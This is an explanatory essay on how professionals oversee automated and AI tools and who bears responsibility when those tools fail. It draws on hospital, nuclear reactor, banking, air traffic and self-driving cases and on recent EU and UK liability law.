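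*Trust Me*, an essay by a teacher of legal ethics, questions how long lawyers should keep double-checking AI's work. It says checking is part of a lawyer's duty for now because the systems are unproven, but expects that AI will soon do much legal work better than lawyers, who may then be wise to trust it. Lawyers would still persuade, help clients decide what they want, and share responsibility for difficult choices. Trusting AI would follow from the condition for useful overrides if lawyers' corrections came to spoil more good answers than they repaired.

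Lawyers would need something like the recall figures they have for document review to know when that point has come. These are harder to get for legal research, because nobody has a complete list of the cases that a good answer should include. A firm could collect disputes in which the judge named the decisive authorities, and count how often the tool finds them from the facts alone. The judgments would have to be recent, because the model may have been trained on older ones.

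## Sharing understanding and responsibility within an organisation

A law firm that tests its research tool in this way will probably give the job to a few people, and its other lawyers will rely on what they find. Hospitals and banks also divide up knowledge of their tools, because hardly anyone has the time or training to learn it all. This can work well, but only if each person hears what the others know in time to use it.

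### Who knows what

In the invented hospital with the sepsis alert, four roles matter.

| Role | What this person knows or can do | What the others need from this person |
|---|---|---|
| User, such as a ward nurse | Has operational understanding of the software and knows the patient | Reports of missed patients, odd alerts and workarounds |
| Validator, on the hospital's test team | Knows how often the software is right, for each group of patients | Error rates and operating limits that ward staff can apply |
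| Engineer, at the manufacturer | Knows which data the software reads and how it processes them | Input requirements, known faults and notice of updates |
| Manager | Can restrict or withdraw the software | A stated threshold for withdrawing it, and a fallback |

Suppose the hospital's laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre instead of micromoles per litre. A result of 4 milligrams per decilitre means severe kidney failure and equals about 354 micromoles per litre. The software still expects the old unit, so it treats the result as 4 micromoles per litre and lowers the patient's score. The nurse doesn't notice, because the only effect is that some alerts never appear. The engineer knows which unit the software expects but hasn't heard about the change. The test team could find the missed patients only by checking people who had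 no alert. The manager could switch the software off within minutes but doesn't know of any reason to do so.

The laboratory could have prevented this by keeping a list of every system that reads its results and warning the engineers first. Failing that, nurses could report septic patients who had no alert. Somebody has to collect the reports from all the wards, because five such patients in a week suggest a fault, but a ward that sees only one could take it for bad luck.

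The worst accident at an American nuclear power station happened partly because a warning never reached the operators. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, and asked the company to send operators clearer instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted.

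### Reactor operators licensed for one plant

Nuclear regulators want the people at the controls, called operators, to have much of this knowledge themselves. Each operator holds a personal licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations, a licence covers a single facility and only the controls it names. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the employer. To keep the licence active at a power reactor, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to licensed work.

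The NRC's *Written examination* lists 14 subjects for the entry test for operators, starting with the physics of fission and including the "failure modes, and automatic and manual features" of the control and safety systems. Operators therefore learn some of what an engineer knows as well as how to use the equipment.

After that, they requalify in cycles of no more than two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test. In the standard programme, they practise responding to a loss of coolant and controlling the water supply manually every year, and handling a malfunction of an automatic control system every two years. They can do much of this on a simulator that closely resembles their own control room. They must also keep up with changes to the plant's design and procedures. Airline rules that count take-offs and landings cover much less of what a person needs when automation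 fails.

These rules describe what operators must do, but they are not evidence of how well licensing works. The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed, yet a presidential commission found their training greatly deficient. A light on their control panel also showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. Licensing is also expensive, and it suits a reactor because reactors change slowly, whereas a hospital could hardly license every nurse for every version of every tool.

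The NRC now relaxes the requirement where safety depends less on people. Its new, optional licensing framework took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a category of plant under this framework whose design meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. Such plants may use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones, but these operators must still meet the requirements in the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*. The designer must prove that the plant doesn't need human help before the demands on staff are reduced, and few makers of clinical or legal software have offered comparable proof.

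### Banks and "effective challenge"

A loan officer who uses a statistical model to estimate whether a borrower will default usually can't judge the model itself, so banks have other staff test it. American guidance from 2011 recommended that these validators generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model. Three federal regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

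The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance advises it to explain the model's limits to those concerned and to restrict or closely monitor its use. A bank that buys a model may not be able to see the code, but it should still test the model and compare its outputs with what happens.

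The guidance does not require banks to appoint separate validators. It sets no enforceable standards and gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the bank's organisational structure, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as new and changing quickly, so a bank's language models currently fall outside its most developed method of testing. Under the guidance, banks should rely on their own governance for these systems. The OCC announced that the regulators would ask for information about how banks use them.

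Separate validators can still approve a flawed model. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, after its model-review group approved a new model that roughly halved the portfolio's reported risk. The bank's own investigation found that the review had not been rigorous enough, that the traders' unit had pressed for quick approval, and that staff ran part of the calculation on manual spreadsheets. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. For a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, that gives a change of 20 per cent instead of 40, so the portfolio looked less volatile than it was. The reviewers were formally independent but apparently lacked the resources or the standing to block the model.

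### Air traffic controllers and imperfect tools

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied people who work every day with tools they know are unreliable in places. They observed air traffic controllers in two British operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators, and held discussions of about an hour with 12 controllers. One of the controllers' tools predicts when two aircraft will come too close to each other. One controller recalled that at least half of the possible conflicts it displayed were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding those out. Another thought a tool was right 90 per cent of the time and had learned from experience where to be careful with the rest.

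Procter and Rouncefield describe controllers as knowing the "contours" of a tool's trustworthiness. Controllers learn these by using the tool and by talking to their watch, the group that works the same shifts. One controller described constantly swapping tips and shortcuts. Different watches use the same equipment differently.

The study concludes that the work is safe despite imperfect tools because controllers can tell when the tools' behaviour is dependable. The interviews are stronger evidence that controllers have this knowledge than that it keeps aircraft safe. Procter and Rouncefield did not measure safety or compare controllers who knew more with those who knew less. British airspace also has other protections, such as onboard collision-avoidance systems and wide margins between aircraft.

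Controllers see within minutes whether two aircraft would have come too close, so they learn about the tool's false alarms. They learn much less about the conflicts it misses, which are presumably rarer. The tips controllers share with each other can also be wrong, or go out of date when the tool is updated. Procter and Rouncefield consider this informal sharing as important as formal training, so employers have good reason to collect the tips and have engineers check them.

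In August 2023, Britain's flight-plan software failed in a different way, and users' knowledge didn't help. It received a plan containing two places with the same code name, and both the main system and its backup shut down. Staff restricted traffic and entered plans by hand at a fraction of the normal rate. The aircraft stayed safe, but the failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys. An independent review found that engineers had waited more than four hours before asking the manufacturer for help.

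The time available explains much of the difference between these workplaces. A reactor operator may have minutes to act and must already know what an engineer would advise. A bank can usually wait for its validators, so the loan officer needs to know only what they found. A ward nurse with a sepsis alert falls in between. Like the controllers, she needs to know when to doubt the alert, but she can't discover which patients it misses and depends on the test team for that.

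### Must responsibility follow control?

If the creatinine mix-up harms a patient, the complaint will probably name the nurse or doctor who was on duty. An argument against blaming them runs as follows:

1. It is unfair to blame someone for harm that they could neither foresee nor prevent.
2. Some professionals can neither foresee nor prevent the harm their tools do.
3. Their organisations must therefore give them control or relieve them of the blame.

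The first premise is hard to reject if it is only about blame, but people can owe things without being to blame. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause at work, even if it hired and trained them well. A doctor who made no mistake may still owe the patient an explanation. So the premise rules out punishing or reproaching a professional, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the patient or who should talk to her.

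Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as foreseeing harm. Suppose 1 in 50 discharge drafts contains a serious error, and a doctor who knows this signs 100 of them unread. She can't tell which drafts are wrong, but she should expect about two to contain serious errors, and the chance that none does is only about 13 per cent, so she can't plead that the harm was unforeseeable. The pharmacist who has 90 seconds for each proposal can't check them all, but she can tell her manager so in writing. The premise is therefore true of fewer professionals than it may seem, though it does hold for the nurse, who had no way of knowing that the software was misreading a laboratory unit.

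Defenders of blame can also reply that nobody has to use a tool. A driver who falls asleep can't steer, but we blame him for setting out exhausted. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who uses a chatbot to find cases without learning that it can invent them is responsible for the result, however convincing the invented cases were.

This reply works well for professionals who choose their own tools, but it is much weaker for the pharmacist, whose manager chose the software and who could avoid it only by quitting. It also fails if the choice was good. A doctor who uses a well-tested tool within its operating limits takes a justified risk, and if the tool errs, she has had bad luck. The reply applies at least as strongly to the manager who bought the tool and the developer who sold it, since they usually had more time and better information when they chose.

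An organisation can either give professionals more control over a tool or relieve them of blame. More control is the wrong remedy if professionals tend to override the tool when it is right. The organisation can instead limit a professional's duty to the part she can perform, such as choosing suitable patients for autonomous eye screening. But if nobody formally accepts the rest of that duty, the patient no longer has anyone to hold responsible for it.

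### Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest a machine is unfairly blamed for a failure they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person nearest the machine similarly protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish's main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the early criticism fell on the plant's operators and the plane's pilots.

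The death of a woman in Arizona in 2018 partly fits Elish's description. An Uber test car struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the staff in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, and federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The driver therefore bore some responsibility, but Elish's idea is a useful reason to ask who else did.

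The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described the opposite danger, that the blame falls on nobody, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that a machine that learns in use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict, so neither has the control that moral responsibility requires. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

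Matthias's argument has the same weakness as the second premise above. A developer may be unable to predict a particular error but still know that errors will occur, roughly how often, and what limits would make them less harmful. Releasing the system without those limits is someone's choice. In practice, responsibility is more often divided among several people than absent. In the creatinine case, the laboratory, the engineer, the test team and the manager each left out one modest precaution, and no single omission looks serious enough to explain a death.

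Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was more at fault.

### Oversight that makes a flawed tool acceptable

Organisations often require a person to review what an automated tool produces. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also argued that the policies do harm. An agency can reassure critics of a doubtful algorithm by promising that an official will always have the final say. The agency then adopts an algorithm it might otherwise have had to drop, and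 the official gets the blame when something goes wrong.

Interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies suggest how this might happen without anyone intending it (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026, *To LLM, or Not to LLM*). Participants were generally comfortable with a language model if a person was clearly responsible for the outcome. They hesitated if responsibility was unclear, and some teams dropped a capable system for that reason. One engineer remembered a project in which the breakthrough came from "making the role clearer" rather than from improving the model.

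Clear roles are worth having, and these teams also narrowed tasks and added review steps. But if a company approves a system because it has a named owner, it could do so without checking whether that person can spot the system's errors. Vishwarupe and colleagues asked what made a system acceptable within the company, but did not test whether the reviews worked.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review. His evidence concerns government, where people can't take their case to another provider, so public review may suit a private clinic less well. Requiring evidence suits any workplace that can test its reviewers' overrides. Dropping the requirement for human review without replacing it with such tests would leave people with less protection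 than a weak review gives them.

### The case for a named professional

A patient harmed by the creatinine mix-up would have trouble working out which of several departments and companies made the mistake. If one doctor answers for her care, she knows whom to ask and whom to report. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, describes the safeguards that apply to such a doctor, who has a licence as evidence of competence, owes the patient loyalty and care, and can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence. It also points out that the threat of discipline may bring a person back to professional standards but is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system behaves.

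The same article limits the argument by pointing out that a licensed professional who doesn't understand the technology isn't qualified to supervise it. Her name on the document would therefore do little for the patient beyond providing someone to sue. The article proposes licensing the systems themselves in advance when they advise people without supervision.

Being accountable for a result may also make professionals check more carefully. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would be accountable for their accuracy in a simulated flight task. These students made fewer automation bias errors than students who were accountable for other things or not accountable at all. In the group's earlier simulator experiment with 25 airline pilots, telling pilots that they were accountable had no such effect. But pilots who felt accountable, regardless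 of what they were told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, so it is uncertain how much an employer or a court can achieve by assigning responsibility.

Motivation to check a tool's outputs helps only a professional who has the means to do so, and fear of a lawsuit may also lead her to reject more correct outputs. The argument for holding a named professional responsible is therefore convincing for errors she has the time and information to catch. For other errors, she can still be the patient's first point of contact, while the hospital or the manufacturer pays compensation.

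### How two laws divide liability

In most countries, a patient injured by a doctor's careless use of software can sue for negligence, and the employer usually pays if the doctor was an employee. Suing the software's developer has been harder, partly because courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive settles that question for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the patient has shown that it is likely.

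Suppose defective software recommends the wrong dose and a hospital doctor carelessly approves it. The patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, because the directive doesn't let the manufacturer pay less when someone else also made a mistake. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The patient can also sue the hospital directly. But a wrong output doesn't necessarily mean the software is defective, since even good software makes some errors. Courts will have to decide how many errors the public must expect. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a client who loses a contract dispute because of an invented citation still has to claim against the lawyer.

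Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to giving responsibility to whoever has control, although its main provisions are not yet in force. A company that wants its car recognised as self-driving must show that the car drives at least as safely as a careful and competent human, and accept responsibility for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light, but she remains responsible for what she controls, such as insurance.

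The car may prompt her to take over, and she loses the immunity if she doesn't do so within a set period. The Act requires that period to be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must be able to deal safely with a driver who doesn't respond.
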